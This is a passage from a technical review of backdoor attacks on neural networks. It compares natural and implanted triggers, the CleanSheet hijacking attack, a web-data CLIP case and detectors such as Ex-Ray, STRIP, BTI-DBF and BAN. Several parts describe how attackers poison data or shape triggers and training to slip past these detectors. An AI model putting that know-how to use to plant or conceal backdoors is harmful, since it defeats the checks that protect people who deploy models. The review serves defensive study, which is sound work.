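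Composite triggers show a problem with using size in place of human judgement. The mask replaces half of the picture, and in one example from the study the new half resembles part of an airplane. A cat picture altered this way is no longer clearly a picture of a cat, so it is doubtful that the trigger meets the third condition. Tao and colleagues call the high success rate unsurprising. The trigger is close to the extreme case that Liu, Shen and colleagues described, in which most of the picture comes from another class. The near-perfect success rates for composites are therefore weak evidence of a hidden vulnerability.

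Taking the best result from five or six target classes also raises the figures. This is fair for an attacker who wants any wrong label, but an attacker who needs a stop sign to be classified as a speed-limit sign can't choose the easiest class. The selection probably makes little difference for patches, since nearly every all-class patch on CIFAR-10 models succeeded more than 80% of the time, whatever the target class. It matters more for dynamic triggers, where the median success rate for most models was around 70%.

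With these qualifications, the claim is best supported for patches and for faint patterns that cover the whole image. A computed patch of modest size can control the output of most ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the VGG16 example shows that the same can happen on ImageNet.

### Whether these are adversarial patches renamed

The natural patch backdoors are adversarial patches. Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker, published five years earlier, meets all three conditions of the definition. The blend triggers are targeted universal perturbations with a looser limit. Blending in a picture at a strength of 0.2, the study's maximum, can change a pixel value by up to 51 on the 0-to-255 scale, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed 10. The contrast Tao and colleagues draw with universal perturbations disappears once these targeted and visible versions are included.

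Filters, style changes and frequency changes meaningfully extend the idea of natural backdoors, because they reveal weaknesses in clean models that a search for one fixed pixel pattern would describe poorly.

The dynamic triggers raise a problem for the definition. It requires one transformation g for all images to exclude ordinary adversarial examples. But a neural network that designs a new patch for each image also counts as one transformation, and so would a fixed program that computes a new adversarial example for each image. The definition would need a limit on how complicated g may be, and the results for dynamic and input-aware triggers depend on where that limit is set.

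The study's results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, whose hand-picked patches rarely fooled clean ImageNet classifiers. Tao and colleagues adjusted each patch against hundreds of images using an optimiser, which can find small, effective patches that a person would miss.

Tao and colleagues also argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as implanted ones, or more dangerous when the natural trigger is smaller and harder to notice. The size comparison is uneven because the natural trigger is optimised, while the attacker made no effort to shrink the implanted one. An attacker can also keep an implanted backdoor for their own use. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), a theoretical work, describes backdoors that require a secret key held only by the malicious trainer and his friends.

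In the same work, a natural adversarial example for an input of d numbers requires a change of roughly √d, while a backdoored input requires only about d^ε for some small ε. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388 and d^0.1 is 3.3. These are growth rates for a mathematical construction that alters each input separately, so they don't apply directly to patches. They do show that an attacker who tampers with a model can succeed with smaller changes than an ordinarily trained model would require.

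### Where the natural triggers come from

To find the cause, Tao and colleagues tested whether a natural trigger for some models also works on others. They used eight CIFAR-10 classifiers and computed each trigger on three of them at once, so that it would not depend on the quirks of a single network. They made four triggers, all with cats (class 3) as the target class. One patch trigger and one feature-based trigger were for images from all classes, and a second trigger of each type was only for images of dogs (class 5), the victim class.

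Most of these triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time on the five networks that the search had not used. The weakest, the feature-based trigger for all classes, still worked on about half of the test images on three of those networks. The networks had different architectures but were trained on the same images, so the team named the dataset as the main cause. They suspect that the models all rely on the same superficial details in those images.

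Triggers computed on two VGG networks worked well on other VGG networks but much less well on other architectures. The exception was the patch that made networks classify dogs as cats, which worked on almost every network. The team also retrained one network from scratch several times, changing one training setting each time. Smaller training batches lowered the success rates by about 20 percentage points, but the triggers generally still worked on around half of the images.

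These experiments show that the triggers don't depend on one network. They are weaker evidence that the triggers come from the dataset, because every network was trained on CIFAR-10. A cause that all image classifiers share, such as the way gradient descent selects features, would produce the same transfer. Universal perturbations also transfer between networks trained on the same data. Dogs and cats are easy to confuse, so the patch that worked almost everywhere may have worked because the two classes are similar. Comparing networks trained on different datasets would be a better test.

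### Triggers computed without the model

The CleanSheet attack, from *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to such a test. In this attack, the attacker has some of the training data but no access to the model. This is often realistic, since many developers train on public datasets.

The attacker trains several substitute models on the data she has, then looks for a mask and a pattern that work on all of them, using essentially the objective of Neural Cleanse. A trigger fitted to one substitute often fails on the real target, so CleanSheet adds two steps. While the substitutes train, the others are also trained on the most accurate one's class probabilities, which contain more information than plain labels. The program also adjusts the trigger to each substitute in turn and averages the results. Across four CIFAR-10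 models, these two steps raised the trigger's success rate from between 25% and 53% of images to at least 93%.

Ge and colleagues tested the attack on 79 normally trained models. Its average success rate was 98.7% on CIFAR-10, 97.5% on CIFAR-100 (a version with a hundred classes), 95.0% on house numbers and 91.8% on traffic signs.

ImageNet, which consists of realistic photographs, was much harder. The reported average of about 70% counts an attack as successful if the target class is among the model's five highest scores. The target came first for only about 43% of images, averaged over the 15 models with all 1,000 classes. The attacker had training data for just 100 of those classes. Access to the target model still gave the attacker a large advantage, raising the rate on one network from 53.82% to 98.56%.

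The study also varied the overlap between the attacker's data and the target's. With no images in common, the trigger still succeeded 93.88% of the time on one CIFAR-10 model and 75.81% on the same architecture trained on CIFAR-100. In another test, the attacker and the target had CIFAR-10 data in different proportions, and the success rate averaged 95.43% over 18 models. The weakness evidently comes from something that pictures of a class have in common rather than from particular training images, which supports the explanation based on the data.

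The two teams disagree about what that something is. Tao and colleagues attribute it to superficial details that a more varied dataset might remove. Ge and colleagues think the triggers capture the features that properly identify a class, such as an elephant's ears, tusks and trunk. Their triggers contain some visible features of the target class, as the junco patch did. If they are right, collecting more varied pictures won't solve the problem, because a good classifier ought to respond to tusks. Neither team ran an experiment to test which explanation is right.

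Ge and colleagues distinguish CleanSheet from universal perturbations, which they say exploit less meaningful features of a particular model. Two older universal attacks had average success rates of only 30.09% and 37.98% on CIFAR-10 models that the attacker couldn't access. But those attacks have to keep their changes small, whereas CleanSheet's triggers can be conspicuous. The comparison shows that a visible, averaged trigger transfers better, but not that the two kinds of attack exploit different weaknesses.

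This study checked whether people still recognise the pictures, which the 2022 study did not. Twenty volunteers looked at 50 images with triggers at various strengths. With triggers at full strength, they named the correct class 94.2% of the time, but 43% of responses described the picture as abnormal. At 60% strength, recognition rose to 97.2%, only 11.1% of responses called the picture abnormal, and the trigger still fooled the models 74.80% of the time. The triggers still worked after being printed and photographed, with an average success rate of 68.2% on ten models.

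Adversarial training reduces the weakness, but it is unclear by how much. CleanSheet's triggers succeeded between 5.6% and 33.8% of the time on seven adversarially trained CIFAR-100 models, but they had been fitted to ordinary substitute models rather than adversarially trained ones. Tao and colleagues searched adversarially trained ImageNet models directly and found patches that succeeded more than 70% of the time when the training was mild. With the strongest training they tried, the patch exceeded the size limit, but the model's accuracy had fallen from 75.80% to 56.13%.

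### Objects and captions already in the data

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) uses the term "natural backdoor" in a different sense. It describes a search for everyday objects that already appear beside other things in image collections such as ImageNet. An attacker who wants to use a physical object as a trigger normally has to photograph it with many different subjects. If suitable photographs already exist, the attacker only has to relabel them, and the resulting models behave like those trained on specially collected pictures. The trigger occurs naturally, but the attacker still has to change the labels, so in the terms used for other attacks this is an implanted backdoor.

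One case is harder to classify. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find poisoned images in the data for CLIP models. They used CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned pictures from the web, of which 2.3 million were still available.

Their method looks for pictures that sit in unusually empty surroundings. For a picture q, the program measures the distance d(q), in CLIP's common space, to its sixteenth-nearest neighbour in a random batch. In its simplest form, the outlier score is

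score(q) = average of d(q) / d(o) over the sixteen nearest neighbours o

A score well above 1 means q is more isolated than its neighbours. Images with an implanted trigger tend to score high because the model places them close together and far from all other images, and a small batch rarely contains many of them.

When Huang and colleagues applied a refined version of this score to the original collection, without any planted images, the top of the list included many similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." The 798 pictures of this kind made up about 0.03% of the collection, and a deliberate attack on CLIP can succeed by poisoning 0.01% of its training data.

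The team then adapted Neural Cleanse to search for a pattern that makes the model match any picture with that caption. The pattern recovered from their own CLIP model succeeded on 92.38% of ImageNet test images, and one recovered from a public OpenCLIP model succeeded on 98.92%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the web data contained an unintentional backdoor and that the public model had learned it.

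They anticipated the objection that they had merely computed a targeted universal perturbation. As a control, they ran the search twice more with "a photo of great white shark" as the target caption, and the patterns succeeded only 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. But the cake search started from a picture of the birthday cake, while the shark searches started from random values. The starting point can determine what such a search finds, as ABS's inventors showed with the yellow rectangle and the wing. A fair control would have started from a picture of a shark, and preferably covered more than one class.

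The size of the patterns also matters, because replacing half of a picture fools nearly every clean model. The cake search began with the cake covering the entire image, and Huang and colleagues show the final patterns but don't give their sizes. The link to the public model is also indirect, because they counted the 798 pictures in CC3M, while that model was trained on CC12M, a larger collection.

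The caption also doesn't look like a wrong label, since the pictures apparently do show birthday cakes. A model that recognises a cake pasted onto another picture is doing much the same as one that recognises a toaster sticker. The repetition sets this case apart, because it may have tied one kind of picture to one caption much more tightly than usual. Removing the 798 pictures and retraining would test this directly. Huang and colleagues ran that kind of experiment on backdoors they had planted, and removing the most isolated 10% of images cut the success rate of a patch trigger from 100% to zero. They did not report the same test for the cake pictures.

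## Tests for telling an implanted trigger from a natural one

Someone who has the training data can remove the suspicious images and retrain the model. The user of a downloaded model has only the weights and perhaps a few clean images per class. A scanner can compute a working trigger from these, but the user still has to judge whether someone implanted it. To do so, the user needs a property that distinguishes implanted triggers from natural ones. Researchers first proposed small size, but this test fails on clean models with similar classes. They have also compared which features a trigger activates, how it behaves when someone blends the triggered image with others, and how well it survives attempts to repair the model.

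### Comparing a trigger with the difference between two classes

The junco patch and the symbol on the blue octagon both consist of features that the model already uses to tell the two classes apart. A purple polygon that an attacker stamps on a traffic sign usually has nothing to do with the difference between that sign and another. Ex-Ray, the filter that Liu, Shen and colleagues tested on TrojAI models, therefore treats a trigger as natural if its features largely agree with those that separate the victim class V from the target class T.

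They make this comparison inside the network, in a late layer that consists of feature maps, each of which records where one filter responded to the image. Let g(x) be the feature maps for image x and h the remaining layers, so that f(x) = h(g(x)). A mask M assigns each feature map a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the map keeps its values, at 1 it takes the values from another image, and in between it mixes the two. For an image v of the victim class and an image t of the target class, the mask has to meet two conditions:

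- h((1 − M)·g(v) + M·g(t)) = T
- h((1 − M)·g(t) + M·g(v)) = V

Copying the selected features from the target image into the victim image must change the victim image's label to T, and copying the same features the other way must change the target image's label to V. Copying every feature always works, so the program starts with a mask of ones and shrinks it. It minimises the sum of the mask's entries plus a penalty for each condition. The penalty has a large weight while the condition fails and a small one once it holds, so that the optimisation then mainly reduces the mask's size. To find a mask for two classes instead of two images, the program pairs their images at random, which requires m pairs instead of m² for m images per class.

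The second condition is needed because a trigger can work by suppressing features of the victim class instead of adding features of the target class. In one clean model, the trigger resembled the symbol of the target sign, but the masks shared only one entry when computed with the first condition alone, and many when computed with both.

The whole test has three steps:

1. Compute the mask M₁ that separates victim images from target images.
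2. Compute the mask M₂ that separates victim images from the same images with the trigger.
3. Call the trigger natural if Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂), where β is a threshold between 0 and 1.

As an invented example, suppose a layer has five feature maps and M₁ is (0, 0.2, 1, 0, 0.8), which sums to 2. A natural trigger might produce the mask (0, 0, 1, 0.1, 0.6), which sums to 1.7. Adding the smaller of the two entries at each position gives 1.6, or 94% of the smaller mask's sum. An implanted trigger might produce (1, 0.2, 0, 0.8, 0), for which the same calculation gives 0.2, or 10%.

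Two different masks can also have the same effect, especially if the program had few images. Ex-Ray therefore tries each mask in the other's place, using M₁ to swap features between plain and triggered victim images and M₂ to swap them between the two classes. If more than 80% of the labels change as intended in every direction, it classifies the trigger as natural. It classifies a model as clean if all the triggers the scanner found are natural. Ex-Ray took an average of 95 seconds per model, compared with 337 seconds for the ABS scan that produced the triggers.

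Simply measuring the distance between triggered images and target images inside the network does not work as well. The distance between their average feature maps was 0.59 in a backdoored model with a purple polygon as its trigger and 0.74 in the clean model with the blue octagons, so images with the natural trigger were farther from the target images than those with the implanted one. Using only the 10% of neurons that contributed most to the classification gave nearly equal distances, 0.22 for the backdoored model and 0.21 for the clean one. Liu, Shen and colleagues explain that such neurons matter for recognising one class, while Ex-Ray looks for neurons that distinguish two classes.

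### What Ex-Ray gains and loses

The table shows the results of ABS alone and with Ex-Ray as a filter.

| Models | Backdoors detected by ABS | With Ex-Ray | Clean models flagged by ABS | With Ex-Ray | Accuracy of ABS | With Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 | 71.0% | 88.3% |
| TrojAI round 2, colour filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 | 62.6% | 87.4% |
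| TrojAI round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 | 70.2% | 87.0% |
| TrojAI round 3, colour filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 | 52.8% | 81.2% |
| TrojAI round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 | 44.2% | 85.9% |
| TrojAI round 4, colour filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 | 53.1% | 80.9% |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 | 70.8% | 100% |

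Ex-Ray removed between 78% and 100% of the false alarms and lost between 0% and 30% of the backdoors that ABS had detected. Overall accuracy rose by at least 17 percentage points, and by more than 41 in the best case, the polygons of round 4. However, a rule that calls every model clean would have been right 77.9% of the time there, only 8 points below Ex-Ray's 85.9%. In round 2, Ex-Ray beat the same rule by almost 22 points on polygons.

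The official test models provide better evidence, because the competitors did not know which of them had backdoors. Ex-Ray raised the AUC of ABS from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4. The combination came first in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3. But the team had first tuned its settings on hundreds of labelled models from the same rounds. Someone checking a single downloaded model would have to choose β without such a collection, although Liu, Shen and colleagues report that results were reasonably stable across settings.

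The filter also works with other scanners. It cut Neural Cleanse's false alarms on round 2 from 332 to 73, but it also reduced the number of backdoors detected from 180 to 127 out of 252. It removed 8 of the 17 false alarms from SRI's trained classifier, along with one real detection.

Ex-Ray was especially useful for large triggers, where ABS alone had flagged nearly every clean model. For composite backdoors, false alarms fell from 20 to 4 out of 20 clean models, and the filter kept all five real detections. For reflections, they fell from 17 to 3, again with no detections lost. For hidden triggers, they fell from 16 to 3, but the filter also rejected one of six backdoors. In one composite model, the attacker had used a car and an airplane together as the trigger for "bird". The recovered pattern contained wheels, which have little in common with birds, so Ex-Ray correctly classified it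 as implanted.

The exact formula seems to matter less than the general idea of comparing a trigger with the classes it connects. In each test on the TrojAI models, the better of the two single-condition versions of Ex-Ray was between 0.4 and 5 percentage points less accurate than the full version. Even the simple distance between feature maps separated clean from backdoored models perfectly on the small ImageNet set, but it scored only 57.2% on the colour filters of round 4.

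### Triggers that share features with the target class

Ex-Ray misclassified one backdoored model as clean because of the trigger's colour. The victim and target classes were signs that differed mainly in border colour, red on one and white on the other, and the implanted trigger was a red polygon. The competition organisers, who acted as the attacker, had apparently chosen the colour by chance. A real attacker could choose it on purpose after looking at the two signs, without knowing anything about the network.

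The filter also makes the opposite mistake when two classes are nearly identical, because it takes an arbitrary-looking natural trigger for an implanted one.

Both mistakes occur because Ex-Ray tests how the network represents a trigger, which is only indirect evidence of how the trigger came to work. A trigger that the attacker computed as a universal perturbation before poisoning would be even harder to identify as implanted. Hirano and Takemoto noticed that such patterns look like objects of the target class, so Ex-Ray would probably classify them as natural. Testing the pattern on a separately trained model would not show whether it was implanted, because natural triggers and universal perturbations both often transfer between models.

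Liu, Shen and colleagues also trained backdoored models to evade their test by adding a term to the training objective that made the feature maps of triggered images resemble those of the target class. With a low weight on this term, ABS and Ex-Ray still separated the backdoored model from 20 clean ones without error. At two higher weights, the test detected the backdoored model but also flagged 20% of the clean ones, while the backdoored model's accuracy fell from 89% to no lower than 87%. At the next weight, the test flagged 65% of the clean models, and the backdoored model's accuracy fell to 82%. The attack therefore made the test much less useful before it seriously reduced the model's accuracy, though the researchers trained only one backdoored model at each weight.

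### Separating benign features during the search

Ex-Ray examines a trigger after a scanner has found it, while BTI-DBF tries to keep ordinary features out of the trigger from the start. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which introduces BTI-DBF, describes Neural Cleanse as a search that uses universal perturbations. It argues that such methods begin with the harder task. Because the defender has clean images but knows nothing about the trigger, it is easier to identify the features the model needs for those images and then look at what remains.

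As before, g stands for the first part of the network and h for the rest, here the fully connected layers at the end. BTI-DBF looks for a mask m that minimises

loss(y, h(m·g(x))) − loss(y, h((1 − m)·g(x)))

over the clean images, where y is the correct class. The result is low if the selected features are enough to classify the image and the remaining ones lead to a wrong label. The program then trains a generator G, a network that turns a clean image into a triggered one, to minimise

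‖m·(g(x) − g(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m)·(g(x) − g(G(x)))‖

while keeping G(x) within a fixed distance of x. The generator thus preserves the benign features and changes the others as much as it can. Neither step involves a target class, so the defender doesn't need a separate search for each one.

This assumes that benign features and backdoor features occupy different parts of the network, and that whatever the model does not need for clean images belongs to the backdoor. But a clean model also has features it does not need, and the two formulas do not ensure that the search finds nothing in such a model. This is a bigger problem if someone uses the result as proof of tampering than if they use it to repair a suspicious model or clean its inputs, as Xu, Huang and colleagues intended.

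The first step can also fail on models that do have a backdoor. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the formula has no penalty on the size of the mask, so it rewards selecting every feature and leaving nothing for the second half. On a model with an ordinary patch backdoor, the entries of the mask added up to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192. In the paper's tests on one type of network, BTI-DBF detected 5 of 20 patch backdoors, none of 20 blended ones and 7 of 20 warping ones. Adding a size penalty raised these counts to 18, 20 and 18.

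The penalty improved detection but did not cleanly separate the features for patch backdoors. With it, the loss on the patch-backdoored model was 0.21 using the selected features and 0.26 using the rest, so either group was enough to classify clean images. For a warping backdoor, the losses were 0.06 and 2.34. Random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.30, so the remaining features were useless for the ordinary task. Xu, Liu and colleagues conclude that such methods depend on backdoor features that stand out strongly, which the simplest triggers don't produce.

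Their own method, BAN, disturbs the network's weights instead of the image. It multiplies every weight w by (1 + δ), choosing a small δ separately for each weight to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. In a backdoored model, they argue, this activates the neurons that lead to the target class, and the errors accumulate there. In a clean model, the errors should spread over all classes. Repeated runs gave varying results, so BAN also computes a mask like BTI-DBF's, with the size penalty, and passes only the supposed backdoor features to the last layer. It flags the model if the predictions concentrate on one class.

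Xu, Liu and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 models, using 20 backdoored models for each combination of three architectures and five kinds of backdoor, plus 20 clean models per architecture. The totals below are sums of their results.

| Method | Backdoored models detected, of 300 | Clean models flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 158 | 0 |
| TABOR | 153 | 0 |
| UNICORN | 243 | 20 |
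| BTI-DBF with size penalty | 260 | 9 |
| BAN | 290 | 0 |

UNICORN's false alarms are to be expected from its decision rule. Wang, Mei and colleagues count a model as backdoored if the search finds any pattern that controls the predictions, so the rule cannot separate natural triggers from implanted ones.

BAN's result is more encouraging. The 60 clean models presumably have natural patches like those that Tao and colleagues found in other CIFAR-10 classifiers, and BAN flagged none of the models. But neither did Neural Cleanse, so they can't have been a hard test for false alarms. Models with two nearly identical classes would have been harder. BAN also assumes that clean models contain no backdoor neurons, which is the point in dispute if a natural trigger uses a neuron that strongly favours one class. Perturbing the weights might also push a clean model's errors towards a few dominant labels,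 as universal perturbations do.

BAN needs access to the model's weights and some correctly labelled images, which in these tests were 1% of the training set. Xu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed mask doesn't always match the actual division between benign and backdoor features.

Some attacks avoid that division. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) use a universal perturbation as the trigger and implant the backdoor so that no small group of neurons stands out. They report that these backdoors resisted five model detectors, including BTI-DBF.

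The penalty on class-related words in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* has the same weakness as Ex-Ray, since an attacker could choose such a word as the trigger. *REFINE* (2025) replaces inversion with model reprogramming, which adapts a model's inputs and outputs without changing its weights. It argues that existing ways of cleaning inputs are inherently limited, because a defender who doesn't know which features belong to the backdoor has to alter all of them, and changes strong enough to disable the trigger can also lower accuracy. This kind of defence may protect the user, but it doesn't determine whether a trigger was implanted or natural.

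### Blending and masking triggered images

Another group of tests examines images as they arrive at a model in use. STRIP blends each incoming image with many clean ones and classifies the mixtures. The predictions normally vary with the clean image, but an implanted trigger keeps producing the target class. STRIP measures this variation with the Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i. The entropy is zero if the model is certain of one class and about 2.3 if it considers ten classes equally likely. STRIP rejects images whose mixtures have unusually low entropy.

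Tao and colleagues tested STRIP on natural triggers for 20 ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. They set the threshold so that STRIP would reject 1% of the clean images. With patches that work on all classes, STRIP let through less than 20% of the triggered images on only 3 of the 20 models. It did so on one model with patches that have a single victim class, and on none with triggers that change the image's features, such as colour filters.

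Tao and colleagues attribute this to the features each trigger uses. An implanted trigger is foreign to the clean images, so it remains distinct when STRIP mixes it with them. A natural trigger uses the same features as ordinary pictures, so it becomes hard to distinguish from the features of the image it is mixed with.

STRIP is therefore a poor defence against natural triggers, but this weakness makes it somewhat useful as a test of origin. If a recovered pattern keeps its effect in nearly all mixtures, that is only weak evidence of an implant, because natural patches did the same on three of the models. Tao and colleagues also ran this experiment only on natural triggers, and relied on earlier work for the claim that STRIP catches implanted ones. Part of the difference could come from trigger strength, since a pattern that succeeds on 80% of clean images may fail in more mixtures than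 one that always works. A convincing comparison would need natural and implanted triggers of equal size and success rate.

PatchCleanser failed on natural triggers mainly because of their size. It covers part of the image with a black patch, tries every position, and accepts the label if the predictions agree. Otherwise it adds a second black patch. The aim is to hide the trigger while leaving enough of the object visible. For the four types of natural trigger that Tao and colleagues tried, the share of images with a guaranteed correct label was close to zero. Many of these triggers extend over a large area, and a mask big enough to hide them would also hide the object. An implanted trigger of the same size should cause the same problem.

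### Triggers that survive pruning and fine-tuning

Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images and then briefly retrains the model. This should disable a backdoor that relies on neurons the ordinary task doesn't need. Tao and colleagues found that it hardly removed natural backdoors from CIFAR-10 models. Two later repair methods had similar results. ANP removes neurons that are especially sensitive to changes in their weights, and NAD retrains the model with a repaired copy as its teacher. A natural trigger uses features that the model learned from normal data, so a method designed to preserve normal behaviour will tend to preserve the trigger too.

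Surviving such a repair does not prove that a trigger is natural, because implanted triggers often survive too. When Xu, Liu and colleagues retrained models on clean images alone, the success rate of a warping trigger fell from 99.4% to 1.1%, but that of a patch fell only to 87.8% and that of a blended picture stayed at 99.99%. The result also depends on the architecture. In *Training with More Confidence*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022) used NAD against the same type of patch backdoor on two CIFAR-10 networks. Afterward, the attack's success rate was 1.3% on a ResNet18 and 98.7% on a VGG16.

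If fine-pruning disables a trigger with little loss of accuracy, the trigger was probably implanted, but its survival is very weak evidence about its origin. Liu, Shen and colleagues likewise found a difference of degree, since the smallest trigger grew more in backdoored models than in clean ones after the same amount of repair. A user with only one model has no second growth curve for comparison.

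Ex-Ray, STRIP and fine-pruning all work to the extent that an implanted trigger uses features or neurons that play little part in recognising ordinary images. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests, because a trigger made from features of the target class could cause all three to fail.

### Retraining that does not distinguish them

A developer who only wants a safer model does not need to tell implanted triggers from natural ones. MOTH hardens a model by increasing the distances between its classes. The distance from one class to another is the size of the smallest pattern that makes the model classify images of the first as the second. MOTH computes such patterns during retraining and teaches the model to give the correct labels despite them. It does not use a pattern's origin, and it can remove both implanted and natural patches.

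Tao and colleagues used MOTH with their own search programs on a CIFAR-10 model. They retrained the model on patches in one experiment and on changes to the image's features in another. The table shows the model's accuracy on clean images and the success rates of triggers computed for the model in each column.

| | Before retraining | After retraining on patches | After retraining on feature changes |
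|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
| Success of patch triggers | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Success of dynamic triggers | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Success of input-aware triggers | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Success of composite triggers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Success of colour filters | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0.00% |
| Success of style changes (DFST) | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

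Retraining on patches cut the success rate of natural patches from 94.99% to 26.93% and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. If the success rate includes the tenth of the test images that already belong to the target class, a patch with no effect would score about 10%, and the new patches pushed only about 19% of the other images into that class. Dynamic and input-aware triggers fell to roughly that 10% baseline.

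The protection depends on the type of trigger used in retraining. Retraining on patches did little against filters and style changes, and retraining on feature changes left the patch at 82%. Neither affected composite triggers, which replace half of the picture. Tao and colleagues suggest that retraining removes superficial details that the model relies on too much, and that a composite may not depend on them. The experiment covers only one model, so the loss of accuracy could differ in others.

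I-BAU also retrains a model without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. Xu, Koffas and colleagues compare it to adversarial training, with an inner search for harmful perturbations and an outer one for weights that resist them. With a single perturbation v shared by all images, the problem is

min over the weights of [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of the average loss(y, f(x + v)) ]

The inner part of I-BAU's optimization looks for the universal perturbation, up to size ε, that does the most damage. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the correct labels. Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, so I-BAU uses implicit gradients to account for this dependence.

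Because triggers resemble universal perturbations, a defender can try to remove a backdoor by searching for harmful universal perturbations and training the model to unlearn them. If an implanted trigger is one of the most harmful perturbations, the search should find it or something close to it, without the defender knowing the target class. The choice of norm and limit matters, because a limit suited to faint patterns would exclude a bright sticker. A successful repair does not reveal whether the model had a backdoor, since an unpoisoned model also has universal perturbations to unlearn.

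### Preventing both kinds during training

NONE, a method by Wang, Ding and colleagues, intervenes while a model is still in training. It is based on the geometry of a stamped patch. If an image had only three numbers and the trigger set the third to a fixed value, all triggered images would lie in one plane. In a real image, the corresponding flat set is called a hyperplane. Wang, Ding and colleagues prove that if a trigger always works and no other trigger does, the region of triggered inputs is exactly one such hyperplane.

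The training method NONE is based on the argument that networks learn these flat regions when neurons behave too linearly. A common type of neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is its weighted input, so it is linear when z is positive. During training, NONE looks for neurons whose z is positive for at least about 95% of the inputs. It removes training images that produce outlying values at these neurons, resets the neurons' weights to new starting values and continues training.

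Qiao et al. and Sun et al. found that one poisoned model responds to many patterns, so the conditions of the proof seldom hold in practice. The proof is better read as motivation for the method than as an explanation of all backdoors.

Wang, Ding and colleagues report that NONE lowered the success rate of implanted triggers by a factor of 54.83 and that of natural ones by a factor of 1.75. But their average success rates for implanted triggers, 93.34% without the defence and 1.91% with it, give a factor of about 49. For natural triggers, the average success rate over four networks fell from about 71% to 41%. The networks' accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points on average, and by 9 points in one case. NONE was also ineffective against a large implanted trigger on CIFAR-10, a square of 20 by 20 pixels covering 39% of the picture, which still succeeded 99.82% of the time.

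NONE cannot test a finished model, since it requires control of the training. The gap between the two factors may not mean that natural backdoors are much harder to prevent, because the two attacks probably did not face the same task. The attacker fixes an implanted trigger before training, and the attack fails if the model doesn't learn that pattern. For the natural triggers, Wang, Ding and colleagues followed the procedure of ABS, which computes a trigger from the trained model. If they ran it again on each defended model, only the natural attack could adapt to the defence. A fairer comparison would also search for new triggers in the defended models trained on poisoned data.

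## Whether a backdoor can be defined apart from the features in the data

Ex-Ray and similar tests look for a property that implanted triggers have and natural triggers lack. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no such property exists in general. In their view, a trigger that an attacker stamps on training images is one more feature of the data, like cat ears or a grassy background, so a defender can single it out only by assuming something about the data or the attack.

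The argument concerns training sets, where the defender has all the images and labels and wants to find the ones an attacker altered. Many defences borrow their approach from robust statistics, which deals with data that an adversary has partly corrupted. Its methods have guarantees because they assume the honest data follow a known pattern, for example that values far from the mean are very rare. Nobody has such a description of photographs, so an unusual image in the training set may be either altered or genuine.

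### Hats and tennis balls

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in the ImageNet training set and left the labels unchanged. When they later added a hat to a picture of something else, the trained model's predictions shifted towards "cat". Cats in hats are rare but plausible, and every label is correct, so someone inspecting the data would find no mistake. The pasted hats look only somewhat realistic, but better photo editing or an image generator could improve them.

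In their other example, Khaddaj and colleagues left the training set unchanged. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and an attacker can make a model predict it by adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else. They also mention the deer antlers in CIFAR-10. Such objects are not always reliable triggers, since Brown and colleagues' picture of a real toaster worked much less well than their computed patch.

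The examples show that some attacks, though not necessarily all, look like ordinary data. A white square on hundreds of mislabelled pictures is easy to recognise as an attack once someone looks at them. But a defence meant to work against every attack also has to handle triggers that look like ordinary features, such as the hats.

### What existing defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumption each one makes, and name a case in which it fails.

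| Assumption | Use in a defence | Case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the network's internal representation | The defender removes outliers there | An attacker who knows the defence makes the two groups overlap |
| The trigger has a certain shape or a small size | The defender searches for a pattern of that kind, as in Neural Cleanse | The trigger is a hat, or something else that breaks the rule and is still hard to notice |
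| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | The defender separates examples that do not help each other | The attacker poisons images without making their labels wrong |
| Features too common for the attacker to alter everywhere are enough for good accuracy | The defender trains an ensemble whose answer cannot change if only a few examples are poisoned | Many useful features occur in only a few examples, so the guarantee covers very small attacks only |

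BTI-DBF and BAN rely on something close to the first assumption, and the attack by Xu, Koffas and colleagues breaks it.

### The strongest feature in the training set

Since a defender has to assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, which ties the assumption to the attack's success. They define a feature as a function φ that assigns 1 or 0 to every image, for example 1 if the image contains cat ears. The feature's support is the set of training examples for which φ is 1. A trigger is a feature under this definition, and its support is the set of poisoned examples.

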